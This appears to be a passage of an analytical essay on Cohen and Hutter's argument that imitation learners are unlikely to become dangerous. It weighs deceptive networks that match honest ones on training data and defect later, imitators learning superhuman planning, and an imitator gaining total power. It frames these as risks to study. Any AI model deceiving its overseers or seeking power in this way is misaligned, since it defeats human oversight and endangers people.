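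The theorems don't settle the dispute. A deceptive network and an honest one that behave identically on the archive have the same log loss there, so any pressure against deception has to come from competition for parameters or from the prior. Cohen and Hutter's objection is therefore strongest for a network with no spare capacity, and the question becomes one of prior volume, which Scherlis and Belrose have begun to measure. They found that networks that generalize badly occupy less volume than those that generalize well, which is mildly encouraging. If deception took 1,000 extra bits to specify, deceptive networks would have about $10^{300}$ times less volume than honest ones, and the worry would be negligible. But an error of 0.001% in the exponent of the Pythia estimate changes the volume by a factor of $10^{3600}$, so a comparison this fine isn't feasible.

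Krueger's worry that an imitator might learn to plan without the limits of human planning is weaker. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model of the whole dataset would then need a cumbersome description of people, as planning like humans in most contexts and optimally in a few. They add that if a small change gives a better explanation, an advanced learner will probably make it. The theorems support this reply if the archive is large. Human limits show up in ordinary mail, so a planner that ignores them keeps predicting slightly worse. If it loses 0.01 nats per exchange, 10,000 exchanges give 100 nats of evidence against it. A deceptive network that waits for a new situation loses no accuracy on the archive, so no such evidence accumulates against it.

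No demonstrator has gained total power over humanity, so a bound on whole trajectories already counts an imitator's gaining it as a departure from the demonstrator's behavior. This answers another possible objection, that an imitator's behavior after gaining power is guesswork because nobody has recorded what a person with that power would do.

The article's conclusion covers only imitators. Cohen and Hutter say that long-term planning agents, including those produced by reinforcement learning, pose a much greater risk and that regulators should treat them differently. A company that trains its mail assistant further to attract more replies can't rely on their argument, even if the argument is right about the original assistant.
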